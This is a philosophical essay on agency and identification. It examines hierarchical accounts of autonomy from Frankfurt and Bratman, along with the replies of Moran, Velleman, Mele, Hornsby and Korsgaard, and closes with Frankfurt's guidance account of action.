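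The default view needs to explain why people normally identify with their desires, and Frankfurt's picture of desire makes this difficult. He describes our most elementary desires as urges that give us no reasons, only the problem of how to respond to them. If all desires are like that, it would be surprising if people usually counted them as their own. Richard Wollheim objected to such pictures, saying that we do not experience our desires merely as stronger or weaker demands for satisfaction. When the smoker thinks of visiting her sister, for example, she usually sees something good about the visit.

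### Self-governing policies

Bratman replaces the second-order volition with a self-governing policy, a long-standing intention about which desires to treat as giving reasons. Someone might have a policy of supporting her concern for honesty in her writing, or of being less prone to impatience with people. Like other plans, these policies resist reconsideration.

According to Bratman, these policies get their authority from helping to keep a person the same person over time. He starts from a broadly Lockean view of personal identity, on which a person at one time is the same person as someone later if enough psychological connections and continuities link them, such as a memory of an earlier experience or an intention formed in March and carried out in June. A policy of honesty helps create and maintain such links, because it leads a writer to check her sources this year and next, and to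 remember last year's corrections. Bratman concludes that when the policy guides her reasoning, she is guiding it, because policies of this kind are part of what makes her one continuing agent. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, places Bratman's model in a tradition on which a person's practical standpoint consists in her psychology having a certain hierarchical structure and way of functioning.

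This reply is stronger than the others because it offers something comparable to the practice of signing. A policy doesn't need a further policy to endorse it, and unlike a passing desire, it connects a person's past to his future, which might explain its authority. But a person may be estranged even from a policy that does this. Hinshelwood describes a meek man who never wants to argue with his friends. Years of meekness have also given him a settled policy of letting that desire guide his decisions. He comes to see that his friends take advantage of him, and he feels stuck in unhealthy friendships because of his policy. The policy still connects his past to his future, but he doesn't identify with it.

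Bratman partly answers this by requiring that such a policy not conflict with the person's other policies of the same kind. If the meek man has also adopted a policy of standing up for himself, he fails this condition. But he may dislike what he sees without yet having adopted a rival policy. Bratman could insist that the policy still speaks for him, since a feeling of estrangement needn't settle where someone stands. That reply is consistent, but it implies that an attitude can have authority without the person identifying with it. Bratman also can't add that a policy contributes to identity only if the person already identifies with it, because that would make his explanation of identification circular.

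Franklin goes further in criticising Bratman, and concludes that grounding an agent's identification at a time in her identity over time is without merit. There is good reason to doubt this grounding, since whether I am the person who moved into this house ten years ago is a different question from where I stand on an offer to sell it. A memory of a childhood humiliation may connect the parts of a life as firmly as any policy, yet it doesn't represent the person's view of anything. Bratman would answer that policies also guide practical reasoning, which memories don't do in the same way. But then this guidance seems to explain the policies' authority at least as much as identity does.

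Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, raise a separate difficulty by asking whether someone could have a policy of treating a desire as giving a reason while believing that it gives none. If she could, the policy only makes her act as if the desire gave her a reason, and it is hard to see why that would make the desire hers in any important sense. If she couldn't, the policy seems to amount to judging that the desire gives her a reason, and Bratman has returned to the kind of evaluative judgement that Watson appealed to.

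Bratman grants that something would be wrong if a person's higher-order attitudes had no systematic connection with her judgements about value, but he denies that those judgements are the basis of ownership. One reason to agree with him is that judgements of value often leave a choice open. A student can judge medicine and music equally worthwhile and then commit herself to medicine. Her interest in medicine then plays a role in her thinking that her interest in music doesn't, although she doesn't think medicine is better. But she still thinks medicine is worth pursuing, and the objection would return if she stopped thinking so.

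Watson's alternative faces the same problem, because a person might be alienated from any particular one of her values even if she can't reject them all at once. Watson later gave up the account.

### Incompleteness and the "ab initio" problem

The Authority Problem concerns which attitudes are a person's own. Similar objections arise for hierarchical accounts of autonomy, which concern whether a person governs herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two. The first is that there is a regress if second-order desires need third-order desires to make them autonomous. The second is that if something else makes them autonomous, the account is incomplete until somebody says what. This second objection is close to the charge of arbitrariness.

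The "ab initio" problem (Latin for "from the beginning"), as Christman named it in his survey, concerns where autonomy starts. If the last endorsement in the series is not autonomous, then a person's autonomy starts from something over which she has no autonomy. Christman's example is a woman whose education and conditioning have led her to regard a subservient life as her true calling. She wants such a life and approves of wanting it. But if conditioning also produced her approval, it is hard to see how that approval could make her desires autonomous.

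Incompleteness is therefore a gap in an explanation, whereas the ab initio problem is an objection to a particular starting point. *Disputing Autonomy* sorts hierarchical theories by how they respond to the regress. Frankfurt and Bratman appeal to the structure of a person's attitudes, and Dworkin, Christman and Mele appeal to the procedure by which she acquired them. Dworkin required that no influence make the process of identification alien to her. Irving Thalberg objected that this requirement starts another regress, because each act of identification would need a higher-level act to secure its independence from such influences.

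The ab initio problem depends on the principle that autonomy can't come from something non-autonomous, which is doubtful as a general claim. A person who governs herself at eighteen once had no capacity to do so, and she acquired it from people and experiences she didn't choose. Christman's case is persuasive for a more specific reason, which is that the person's conditioning shaped her for a subservient role and kept her from questioning it. There is even less reason to apply the principle to agency, since no agent exercised agency in acquiring its first capacity to act.

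In *Actorschap en zelfstandigheid*, Bransen (1998) reviews the debate about whether a hierarchical account of autonomy has a place in an analysis of agency. According to the summary on PhilPeople, he describes the regress, the ab initio problem and the incompleteness problem, and suggests that solving the last would also resolve the other two. This is plausible if the missing element gives an attitude authority without a further endorsement, because the regress could then end in an attitude that has authority. Bransen examines attempts to find that element in value judgements, in the supreme value of coherence and in a decisive act of identification, and finds them all unsatisfactory. He concludes that perhaps we don't need an account of autonomy to understand agency.

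The failure of three attempts to explain autonomy doesn't prove that agency is independent of it. Both might remain unexplained, and they might still be connected. But the failure does remove one reason for thinking that we need a theory of autonomy before we can explain agency. The standard theory of action explains why the smoker's reaching for the packet is an action without first settling which of her desires speaks for her, and nothing in the regress suggests that it can't.

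### From the regress to a presupposition

The regress shows that endorsement doesn't explain its own authority. If someone says that a desire is the agent's own simply because a higher-order attitude favours it, we can ask why that attitude is her own, and a further attitude of the same kind won't answer this. An account on which being an agent consists only in having such endorsements would have the same gap.

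The missing explanation of an endorsing attitude's authority might be some fact about how attitudes work together, such as their stability or their role in reasoning, which a theorist could describe without mentioning an agent. To conclude that endorsement presupposes an agent, we must also show that only the agent's own activity can give an attitude its authority, and that we can't describe that activity without mentioning an agent.

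Sayre-McCord and Smith show that at least one kind of ownership doesn't require the agent's activity. They point out that beliefs and desires vary in stability as well as strength. A mother may be equally confident that the Sydney Swans are the best Australian Rules football team and that her son is a responsible supermarket employee. News of a few bad games would change her mind about the team, but hardly anything would change her mind about her son. On their view, a belief is her own if it is robust, meaning it would survive new experience, information and reflection. The belief is hers whether it survives because the evidence for it is good or because she refuses to look at the evidence.

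They apply the same idea to desire. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to drink not to move her, even though that desire is central to who she is, and they think it would be disingenuous of her to disown it. By this measure, the former monk's urge may also be his own. They allow that the hierarchical account may still be right about which desires a person willingly owns. Their proposal doesn't explain authority, since a person may fully oppose a robust desire. But it shows that anyone who says ownership must come from the agent's activity needs to specify which kind of ownership.

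Bratman's theory contains a better argument for the missing premise. He first described a self-governing policy as a policy of treating a desire as providing a justifying reason. He worried that this was circular, because treating something as a reason looks like the activity he was trying to explain. He therefore replaced the idea of treating a desire as a reason with what he called "end-setting". A desire for an end sets that end if it motivates the agent through practical reasoning that appeals to the end as justifying her action.

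Hinshelwood doubts that this removes the circle. He thinks nobody could appeal to an end as justifying what she does without treating it as a reason, so the account still presupposes the agent's activity. Bratman could reply that the reasoning is a process among mental states, as when a belief about a train and an intention to lecture in Bristol produce an intention to book a seat. This seems to explain the step from ends to means. It less obviously explains justification, since a process can go from an end to a means without anything in it counting as a justification.

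Hierarchical theorists want such a reply because they think agency consists in states and events causing other events. On this causal theory, they can't just say that the agent endorses a desire. They have to say which states and events the endorsing consists in. Hinshelwood thinks this makes the search for a higher-order attitude seem compulsory, and he considers an argument that uses the Authority Problem against the causal theory itself. If the causal theory required a hierarchical account of identification, and no such account could succeed, the causal theory would be false. He rejects this argument as too quick, because the default view explains identification by mental states and their relations without a hierarchy.

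Some defenders of the causal theory make their position harder to defend by adding that only attitudes with which a person identifies can produce her actions. Bratman comes close to this when he describes a person moved by desires from which he is estranged as less the source of his activity than "a locus of forces". Hinshelwood observes that, taken strictly, this makes alienated agency a contradiction. Yet the former monk acts if he gives in and scratches his arm, and so does an addict who goes looking for a dealer. Mele resists the extra claim. Other causal theorists can too, but they would still need to explain identification.

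### Moran's appeal to the agent's activity

Richard Moran thinks a person identifies with a desire insofar as she sees some value in what it is for, and her having the desire responds to her sense that it is worth having. He doesn't look for anything else she must add to the desire to make it hers. Suppose you think you see a friend across the street and want to greet her. When you notice that she is a stranger, the desire normally disappears. You identified with it because it depended on your seeing some good in greeting her. If you still wanted to greet the stranger but saw no point in it, you would be alienated from the desire.

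This fits the former monk well. He can explain his urge by his history, but he sees nothing in its favor, and his conclusion that erotic desire is harmless doesn't weaken the urge. He has to manage it because he can't get rid of it by reasoning.

Moran's account escapes both sides of the Authority Problem. The desire to greet your friend doesn't need a further attitude to approve of it, so no regress begins. On this account, that desire speaks for you, while the monk's urge doesn't speak for him, because yours is a response to what you take to be worth doing. The account also explains why identification should be normal. Most of the time people attend to the world and not to their own minds, and when they change their view of the world, they change what they want. They start treating their desires as objects to manage when this stops working.

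Some cases fit Moran's account less well. The woman who decides to give up her child for adoption, and can't recognise herself in doing so, is responding to her reasons as Moran requires. His supporters can reply that her love for the child also responds to reasons, and that she is torn between a love and a decision that are both hers. A father who loves his son no matter what the son does poses the opposite problem. His love may not depend on any judgement that it is worth having, yet he may identify with it more completely than with anything else in his life.

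Hinshelwood favours Moran's account and thinks it conflicts with the causal theory of agency. On his reading, a desire that someone identifies with is itself an exercise of her rational capacities, not a passive state that becomes active by standing in the right relation to another state. Frankfurt and Bratman try to explain agency, or one form of it, in terms of identification, whereas Moran takes the agent and her capacities as given and explains identification in terms of them. If Moran's order of explanation is right, identification presupposes an agent in the sense that we can explain identification only by mentioning one.

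A hierarchical theorist may object that mental activity also comes in degrees, so we will again need identification to explain what it is to take a full part in holding an attitude for a reason. Hinshelwood answers that this objection assumes the order of explanation that he and Moran reject. His answer is a fair defence, but it doesn't establish the reverse order. He leaves open whether anyone can work out an alternative to the causal theory, and notes that agent-causation has many critics and that some philosophers doubt that mental agency exists.

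A causal theorist could also try to adapt Moran's account by saying that a desire speaks for a person if her judgements about what is worth wanting cause and sustain it, so that it would fade if they changed. This description leaves out the agent, or includes her only as the owner of the judgements. But a judgement can sustain an attitude in the wrong way. A man might think that a loving husband ought to be jealous, and worry so much about being too calm that his nerves make him jealous of everyone his wife meets. If he stopped thinking that jealousy was good, he would stop worrying and would no longer be jealous. His jealousy depends on his judgement about its worth, but it is not a response to reasons, just as the climber's slipping grip was not an action.

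The causal theorist therefore has to say what the right way is, as she had to for bodily movement. She might appeal again to sensitivity, since the husband's jealousy doesn't change with what he learns about the people his wife meets. If she can fill in the details without mentioning an agent, she can accept much of what Moran says about identification and still reject the claim that it presupposes an agent.

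## Whether an agent can be built out of its attitudes

The standard theory of action mentions a person only as the owner of the mental states that cause her movements. David Velleman argued in 1992 that this leaves her out of her own action, but that a causal theorist can include her by adding one more desire. This is perhaps the boldest version of the claim that attitudes constitute an agent, because Velleman identifies the attitude that plays the agent's role.

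### A desire in the role of the agent

In one of Velleman's examples, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his answers get sharper, and they part in anger. He later realises that weeks of grievances had led him to decide to end the friendship, and that this decision had made his answers sharper. The standard theory counts his remarks as actions, because nothing like the climber's attack of nerves came between his attitudes and what he said. But he feels that his resentment was speaking, not him.

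Velleman thought a person could disown any of the attitudes that the standard theory mentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that those attitudes do not amount to the agent's involvement. Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation* reports that Velleman compared this difficulty to the mind-body problem. He was looking for an agent among the workings of the mind, as we look for a mind among the workings of the body.

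He asked what an agent contributes when she takes a full part in what she does, and looked for a mental state that contributes the same thing, much as an engineer might find the pump in an unfamiliar machine by looking for whatever moves the liquid. He refused to add the agent as a further cause alongside her mental states.

Suppose Ines wants to take a job abroad and also wants to stay near her father, who is ill. She steps back from both desires, asks which gives her the better reason to act, and backs that one. Whatever mental state plays her role must drive this review, and it can't be a state she might step back from in turn, because then something else would be doing the reviewing. Velleman proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If Ines sees better reason to stay, this desire adds its force to her desire to stay, which can then win even if it was initially weaker. She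 can't step back from the desire to act in accordance with reasons as she did from the other two, because it is already moving her when she asks whether she has good reason to keep it.

If this works, it answers the Authority Problem. The desire would represent Ines's own standpoint because of its role in her psychology, and no further attitude would have to approve of it.

But it is doubtful that this desire is at work whenever a person takes part in what she does. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* resists the view that practical reasoning must present what one does as justified, and observes that the best-known arguments against that view appeal to clear-eyed weakness of will. A woman who is sure that she shouldn't have another drink may remember where her husband hid the bottle, wait until he is in the bath, and fetch it. Her desire for the drink was stronger than her desire to act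 in accordance with reasons, yet she reasoned carefully about how to get it. If the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the agent's part, it is unclear who did this reasoning.

Velleman's description of the desire also contains the word "act", so we need to know what acting is before we can understand it. He can take an account of acting from the standard theory, which he accepts for tired or resentful people. But then the extra desire, like Frankfurt's second-order volitions, explains only what is special about taking a full part in an action.

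### Mele's replies

Alfred Mele, who defends the standard theory, objects that a desire can play the role of the agent only metaphorically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things.

This means Velleman must be more careful, but it needn't defeat his account. A person's digesting her lunch consists largely in what her stomach does, even though her stomach isn't a person. Velleman could similarly say that Ines's siding with one of her motives consists in a certain desire adding its force to that motive. He would then be claiming that her taking part in an action consists in the way some of her states work, not that some part of her mind is the agent. A constitutive account requires only the first claim.

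Mele's other reply is more damaging. He sees no reason to say that an agent who doesn't identify with a motive fails to participate, rather than participates defectively. The man who quarrelled with his friend listened to what his friend said, found an answer, and chose words that would hurt. He didn't know what was driving him, and that is a defect in how he took part. Mele thinks the so-called disappearing agent is a "shrinking agent". Markus Schlosser adds that we can explain each such case by a capacity the person lacked or didn't use, such as self-control or awareness of his motives, without supposing that he was absent.

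Velleman seems to have conceded much of this. *Agency and Alienation* quotes a footnote in which he says that an agent participates in every action, at least in the sense that he does it. The standard theory isn't meant to explain what makes an action wholehearted, so its failure to do so is no objection to it. Mele's replies therefore seem to answer the charge that the theory leaves out alienated agents, but not the charge that it leaves out agents altogether.

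### Hornsby's objection to the whole project

Hornsby, one such critic, agrees with Mele that an agent is just a human being who acts, but she rejects the causal theory he defends and thinks Velleman's worry was too narrow. Velleman had cited Thomas Nagel, who asked readers to picture the world as a stream of events, each caused by other events or by nothing. Nobody acts in that picture, although many things happen. Hornsby points out that if the picture contains no agents, it contains no tired or resentful agents either, so Velleman can't accept it as the truth about them and look for something extra only when people act wholeheartedly.

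*Agency and Alienation* traces the causal theorist's picture of action to three steps. It is fine to say that Ines stayed because she wanted to be near her father. But the causal theorist first turns her wanting into an item inside her with causal powers, then takes the explanation to mean that this item caused her action, and finally identifies the action with a movement of her body. The resulting chain of items includes nobody who could move.

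David Hume had reasoned similarly. He had learned from anatomy that the will acts first on muscles, nerves and "animal spirits", the fluid that people then believed carried motion through the body. He drew the strange conclusion that we have the power to move only these spirits, not our limbs. Hornsby doesn't think his mistake came from ignorance of modern science. An account that never mentioned an organism could describe every electrochemical event that leads to an arm's going up, and a reader would still be unable to find anybody's raising an arm among those events.

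Hornsby holds that someone raises her arm intentionally if and only if she tries to raise it, in trying exercises her capacity to raise it at will, and her arm goes up because she tries. If a neuroscientist intervenes between a man's trying to raise his arm and the arm's going up, the arm rises because the man tried, but he didn't raise it. A causal theorist has to exclude this case by saying what the right kind of causation is. Hornsby's account excludes it because the neuroscientist preempts the man's capacity to raise his arm at will. Paralysis destroys that capacity, and somebody who holds the arm down thwarts it. People with anarchic hand syndrome, a rare effect of brain injury, have a hand that moves against their will, and its movements don't exercise the capacity.

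Hornsby explains raising an arm by the capacity to raise an arm, which she acknowledges is circular. She thinks the explanation is instructive anyway, because it shows that we can't understand the trying or the movement without supposing someone who is able to move. Velleman had asked how states and events could amount to a person's causing something. Hornsby answers that they can't, even with another state added, because whole human beings act, not parts of their minds.

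### Whether the agent is an extra ingredient

Hornsby thinks agent-causation comes from the same mistake, though she could easily be taken for an agent-causal theorist herself. A driver who slams on her brakes causes the car to stop. She doesn't also cause her slamming on of the brakes, because that event is her doing something, not something separate from her that needs her as its cause.

Agent-causal theorists give the agent a causal role of her own. Others explain agency by causal relations between events, and *Agents and Their Actions* calls this disagreement the deepest division on the subject. When a stone breaks a window, the stone's hitting the glass causes the break. But according to agent-causal theorists, when Ines picks up the phone to turn down the job, she herself causes something to happen, and this can't be reduced to an event causing it.

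C. D. Broad objected that this leaves the timing of an action unexplained. Ines has existed all week, so her existence doesn't explain why she picks up the phone at ten past four. An event, such as her father coughing in the next room, would explain it. Davidson complained that saying she caused the action explains nothing about how it came about. Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Randolph Clarke, is that things have their causal powers because of their properties, so causation by an agent seems to reduce to causation by events.

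An agent-causal theorist might resist the collapse and still accept that Ines has her special power because of how her brain and body are organised. Ines herself, rather than any event in her, would then cause her actions, and a certain structure would still make her an agent. So even a successful argument for agent-causation would show only that, once the structure exists, the agent rather than the structure causes the actions. It wouldn't show that the structure presupposes an agent.

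Most philosophers of action think they can do without this special power. O'Brien reports their reply that the beliefs and desires in their theory are the agent's own, so the theory never left her out. The reply assumes that we can mention something without its being an additional item in the world. For example, a complete list of what each footballer did in a match needn't contain the word "team", but a team still played, even though it wasn't an extra player. Similarly, "Ines turned down the job" mentions Ines, but what makes it true might be a set of events that we could in principle describe without mentioning her.

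Hornsby's arguments don't clearly rule out that an agent can be built out of its attitudes. She says that whoever picks out an action thereby picks out an agent, but that concerns how we identify actions, and she allows that we sometimes know that somebody did something without knowing who. The student of electrochemistry can't find an arm-raising in her notes, but someone who knew the position of every molecule on a chessboard wouldn't find checkmate there either. That comparison also partly supports Hornsby, because checkmate depends on rules that no description of the board contains. A causal theorist can respond by adding the rest of the body, its history and its surroundings to the description. Hornsby holds that no such description will be enough if it leaves out human beings, but her examples mostly show that a description of what goes on inside the skull isn't enough.

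Hornsby (2017), in *Agency time and naturalism*, also examines Davidson's ideas about events and criticises accounts that treat actions as effects of mental states. She argues that we need different conceptions of time and causality to understand agency. If causal theorists are wrong about causation itself, they can't fix their accounts by describing more events.

Hornsby also says that the capacities people exercise in acting depend on their causal complexity. So she can accept that Ines is able to act because of how she is made, while denying that we could explain Ines's acting by starting from her parts. Her objection is mainly about the order of explanation, and it leaves open that agents exist only because certain structures do.

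### Korsgaard on making oneself an agent

Christine Korsgaard shares the worry that the agent disappears, but she regards agency as something a person achieves by acting. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she holds that to act is to make oneself the cause of some end. The critical notice *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* explains that acting therefore requires both efficacy and autonomy. To be efficacious, Ines has to take some suitable means to her end. To be autonomous, she has to bring about the movement herself; it isn't enough that forces at work in her bring it about. On this view, a person can't act without some degree of self-government.

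In *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, Leffler (2019) reconstructs the argument for autonomy. Before acting, a human agent goes through a procedure by which she makes herself a cause. For that cause to be her, and not something in her, she must act as a unified whole. She is unified only if she acts on principles she is prepared to apply in every relevantly similar case. To act on such principles is to follow the categorical imperative, Kant's requirement to act only on maxims that one could will as universal laws.

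The third of these steps is the least obvious. Suppose Ines stays because her desire to stay is moving her now, and she would drop that basis for choosing a minute later for no reason. Korsgaard thinks Ines would then be only a heap of passing impulses, with nothing in her distinct from them. If Ines instead has a principle of putting a sick parent before her career, she can use it to decide between her desires, and she can regard that decision as her own. The principle needn't be rigid. Someone who makes it a rule to keep her promises can still break one to save the world, as long as she revises her rule for a good reason.

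*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* answers this step with a case of Frankfurt's. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption, but she can't bear to sign the papers and sides with her desire to keep the child. She has no principle about other mothers, or about any child she may have later. Korsgaard argues that someone who identifies with one particular desire can mean only "the desire I am acting on now", which is empty. The reviewer replies that a child can want his own blanket, and know that it is a blanket, without wanting any other, even an identical one. The mother can want to be moved by her love for this child in the same way. This seems right, and if it is, a person can side with one of her desires against another without a general principle.

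Korsgaard's argument also applies only to human beings. She thinks that self-consciousness gives people, unlike other animals, a distance from their impulses, so they have to decide which to act on. *Book Review. Self-Constitution* (Chappell 2010) quotes a passage in which she says that an animal's instincts are its principles and constitute its will. So she doesn't claim that a cat must choose its principles before it can stalk a pigeon.

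### Who does the constituting?

If Ines makes herself an agent by choosing to stay with her father, then either she was already an agent and didn't need to make herself one, or she wasn't and nobody was there to choose. Korsgaard calls this the paradox of self-constitution, and she answers it by comparing people with other living things.

Korsgaard, following Aristotle, holds that a giraffe's function is to be a giraffe, to go on being one and to produce others. For example, a giraffe eats leaves and turns them into the tissues it needs to go on eating leaves. The giraffe doesn't exist before this work begins, and the work continues as long as it lives. Chappell concludes that by self-constitution Korsgaard means self-maintenance as much as self-creation. That explains how each of a person's actions can constitute her, not only her first.

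The comparison removes the contradiction for someone who is already an agent. Tuesday's giraffe produces Wednesday's, and Ines may keep herself able to act on principle tomorrow by keeping to her principles today. But the comparison doesn't explain how someone becomes an agent, because the giraffe began as an embryo that other giraffes produced.

Chappell thinks it is a mistake to demand a first act, because rational abilities develop gradually. A child may be unable to read on 1 June and able to read on 1 July, with no particular day on which she first could. This is a good answer to anyone who insists on a date, but it doesn't explain what was there before the agent. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* suggests that what needs unifying is a "proto-agent", the mere heap of incentives. If the heap becomes unified without anyone choosing to unify it, then structure does make an agent,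 but she didn't make herself. If someone chose to unify it, there was an agent before the structure existed.

Korsgaard could avoid both results by saying that a simpler kind of agent begins the process of self-constitution. A small child who acts on instinct could learn by trial and correction to resist some of her impulses, and in time come to act on principles. The agent who begins this process would be of a different kind from the agent who results, so no agent would have to exist before herself. But self-constitution would then explain only how one kind of agent becomes another.

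She might also deny that the paradox calls for this sort of answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her earlier work as an example of dual standpoint theory, the view that we can understand agency only from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do. From that standpoint, Ines never finds that she isn't there yet. Critics find this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain how anyone controls her movements in a world where events cause them. It also gives us no way to tell from the outside whether something has a practical standpoint.

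### Bad and divided action

If acting consists in following rational principles, it seems that nobody could act irrationally. Korsgaard answers that a house with a leaking roof is still a house. Providing shelter is part of what it is to be a house, so a leak is a defect, but a building stops being a house only when it provides shelter badly enough. Likewise, a bad action can still be an action, but a defective one by the standard of what an action is.

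This works only if people can meet the standard to a greater or lesser degree, and *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* argues that Korsgaard's argument doesn't allow for that, because on it someone either has a principle or is a heap of impulses. She introduces degrees by turning from whether a person has an inner constitution to how good it is, and says that better ones unify a person more. But this is a different kind of unity. Canada's constitution lets its foreign minister speak for the country but not a television pundit, which makes Canada one agent in a thin sense even if its government is quarrelling. Freedom from quarrels is a richer kind of unity. Korsgaard has argued only that an agent needs the thin kind, and republics deliberately divide power among their institutions without having defective constitutions.

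Korsgaard's example of a divided agent is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study but feels restless and goes for a walk. He turns into a bookshop to look at a book, meets a friend before he finds it and goes next door with him for a beer, then gets a headache from the noise and leaves before the beer arrives. He ends the evening too unwell to study. The reviewer retells the story with better reasons. The book is a rare edition that Jeremy has been hunting for as a present for his father, and the friend is someone he hopes to win over. Every change of course is now sensible, but the evening goes just as badly. In both versions, Jeremy may fail to lead his life very well that evening, but he is acting the whole time, since he walks, goes into the shop and leaves the bar.

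Chappell gives Korsgaard some support by observing that really wicked people are often less effective than fictional villains. Hitler, at least in his later years, got up at ten, ranted at his generals and slept through the afternoon. But he was still acting when he ranted at his generals and gave them ruinous orders. Chappell also doubts that unity is always a merit, since a person may be right to feel divided between values that really conflict. Division therefore seems to cast more doubt on how well someone acts or governs herself than on whether she is an agent. The thin kind of unity is more plausibly necessary for agency, because if no part of a thing ever acted on behalf of the whole, it would be hard to say that the whole did anything.

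### Two levels of agency

Velleman and Korsgaard both find their accounts easier to defend if they can start from a simpler agent. This suggests a compromise, on which someone must already be a minimal agent, able to act, before she can make plans or endorse her own desires, but having those plans and attitudes constitutes full-blown agency.

Similar divisions are now common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* surveys a family of theories that separate full-fledged action from "mere activity". According to *Agency and Alienation*, Velleman later changed his distinction to one between autonomous action and mere activity.

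The compromise settles part of the dispute. Neither Bratman nor Frankfurt in his 1971 work denied that the toddler and the cat can act, so to that extent the critics and defenders who seemed to disagree were answering different questions.

The compromise may, however, settle the rest by definition. If "full-blown agency" just means agency with plans and endorsements, then plans and endorsements trivially constitute it. The claim is informative only if we can recognise full-blown agency in some other way. Bratman offers one, since he wants to explain how a person can take a stand for or against her own motives, and it is a substantive question whether policies about which desires to treat as reasons can explain this. Velleman offers another in the difference between what a man says himself and what his resentment makes him say. Both are worth explaining, but they are self-government and wholeheartedness,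 and calling them a higher level of agency may add little beyond the name.

Hornsby gives a reason to doubt that there is a single higher level of agency. A woman puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper before catching her bus. She isn't deliberating much, expressing her deepest values or showing much self-control. Her agency isn't defective like the addict's, but it is hardly agency at its fullest either. *Agency and Alienation* proposes that we think instead of an ideal agent, who reflects on herself, controls herself, reasons well, notices her circumstances and acts wholeheartedly. Real people have these qualities to different degrees, and an ordinary action like buying a newspaper doesn't require all of them. If that is right, planning and endorsement contribute to several good qualities in an agent, and there may be no single thing that they constitute.

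Ferrero's question of whether human agency is a simpler kind of agency with further powers added also raises difficulties for the compromise. If it were, we could take away a person's planning and self-criticism on a particular occasion and be left with an action like a cat's. Hornsby says that an addict sometimes acts in a more or less animal way, yet she thinks we understand him as someone failing to use his human capacities. We don't think of a cat chasing a pigeon as failing to resist it. So a person's capacity for planning and endorsement may matter to what she does even when she acts without either. A defender of the two levels can accept this, but must then give up the idea that we could remove the upper level and leave the lower one unchanged.

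The compromise also does not explain what makes something a minimal agent. The standard theorist will say that a cat is an agent because its desires and perceptions cause its movements in the right way. Hornsby will object that no collection of states and events amounts to a cat's doing anything, and she says that Nagel's picture leaves out animals as well as human beings. The two-level solution therefore does not answer the disappearing-agent objection, which now applies at the lower level.

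### Whether either has to come first

On the no-priority view, the agent and the structure depend on each other. An attitude counts as an endorsement only because it belongs to someone who can take sides, and she can take sides only because she has such attitudes. Both sides of the debate have so far assumed instead that either the agent or the structure comes first.

Dependence in both directions isn't always a fault. Neither member of a couple can be a spouse unless the other is, but this isn't mysterious, because a wedding made them both spouses at once and we can describe the wedding without assuming that either was already married. A supporter of the no-priority view ought to say what similarly brings about an agent and her attitudes together. The likeliest answer is a process of development in which a child's desires, her ability to hold back from them and her sense of where she stands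 all take shape together. If we could describe that process without mentioning an agent, it would explain both the agent and the structure of her attitudes, and a causal theorist could accept it. If we couldn't, the view would leave unexplained how agents and their attitudes come to exist, even if it were right that they belong together.

Mutual dependence also can't hold for every structure of attitudes. The toddler acts without any second-order volitions, so her agency doesn't depend on them, even if any she formed would depend on her agency. For planning and endorsement, mutual dependence is plausible at most in agents of the fuller kind.

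The charge of circularity is more plausible when applied to desire itself, at a more basic level. Watson held that to want something is partly to be disposed to try to get it, and on Hornsby's account nobody can try to raise her arm unless she has the capacity to raise it. To understand a desire, then, we need the idea of something that can try. But it is just as hard to understand how a thing could try if it didn't want anything, or at least have some goal that its movements served. If we can't explain either without the other, desires couldn't exist first and then combine to make an agent, nor could an agent exist first and then acquire desires. A causal theorist will want to explain desire without presupposing an agent, by describing a state that moves a creature towards something and corrects its course when it misses. Hornsby's disagreement with the standard theory is also about whether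 such a state is a desire or only behaves like one.

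## Accounts of agency that require no self-government, plans or endorsement

A toddler tugging at a tablecloth and a cat stalking a pigeon both act without governing themselves, planning or endorsing their desires. On the standard theory, their movements are actions because beliefs and desires cause them in the right way, but the simpler the creature, the harder it is to say what it believes. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have proposed several other accounts of what acting consists in, most of which start from animals, single cells or machines rather than human deliberation. These accounts differ widely on where agency begins.

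### Guidance and the spider

Frankfurt's later account of action, in *The Problem of Action* (1978), makes no use of second-order volitions. He held that a movement is an action if the agent is guiding it while it happens, whatever came before it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes the account at length and defends it as an alternative to the causal theory.

On Frankfurt's account, behaviour is purposive when something is in place to correct it if other forces interfere, and when whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the correction. If someone bumps a waiter's arm, the bump explains why his tray tilts but not why he levels it again. A stream also changes course when it meets a fallen rock, but the detour isn't purposive, because the rock explains both the obstruction and the detour. The corrections don't have to happen. In Frankfurt's example, a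 driver coasting downhill is content with the car's speed and direction and never intervenes, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene.

Purposive behaviour isn't always action. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, which is purposive, but he doesn't widen them. Frankfurt therefore counted a movement as action only if the agent himself guides it, not just some mechanism inside him.

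He thought animals show the same contrast. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs. If somebody picks it up and moves its legs, it isn't walking. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* use this example to argue against explaining action by intention. The contrast between acting and being moved is the same in spiders as in people, and spiders neither intend nor deliberate, so intention can't explain the contrast in people.

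Another question in the notes is whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions. The doubt is reasonable, because some jumping spiders take long detours to reach their prey, but a defender of Frankfurt could use a simpler animal as the example. Someone who thinks that human action differs in kind from the spider's is harder to answer, because she will deny that the contrast is the same for both. She still has to explain the spider's walking, though, and plans and second-order volitions are unlikely to help her.

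### Which guidance is the agent's own

Frankfurt's account mentions the agent, so it has to avoid circularity. If guiding one's legs were itself an action, the account would explain action in terms of action. Di Nucci answers that guidance is a passive form of control, which the coasting driver has while doing nothing to the car. He suggests treating it as a disposition, an ability, perhaps never used, to correct or stop a movement. Frankfurt likewise held that when we act, our guidance consists in the working of the corrective mechanism, which we don't itself guide.

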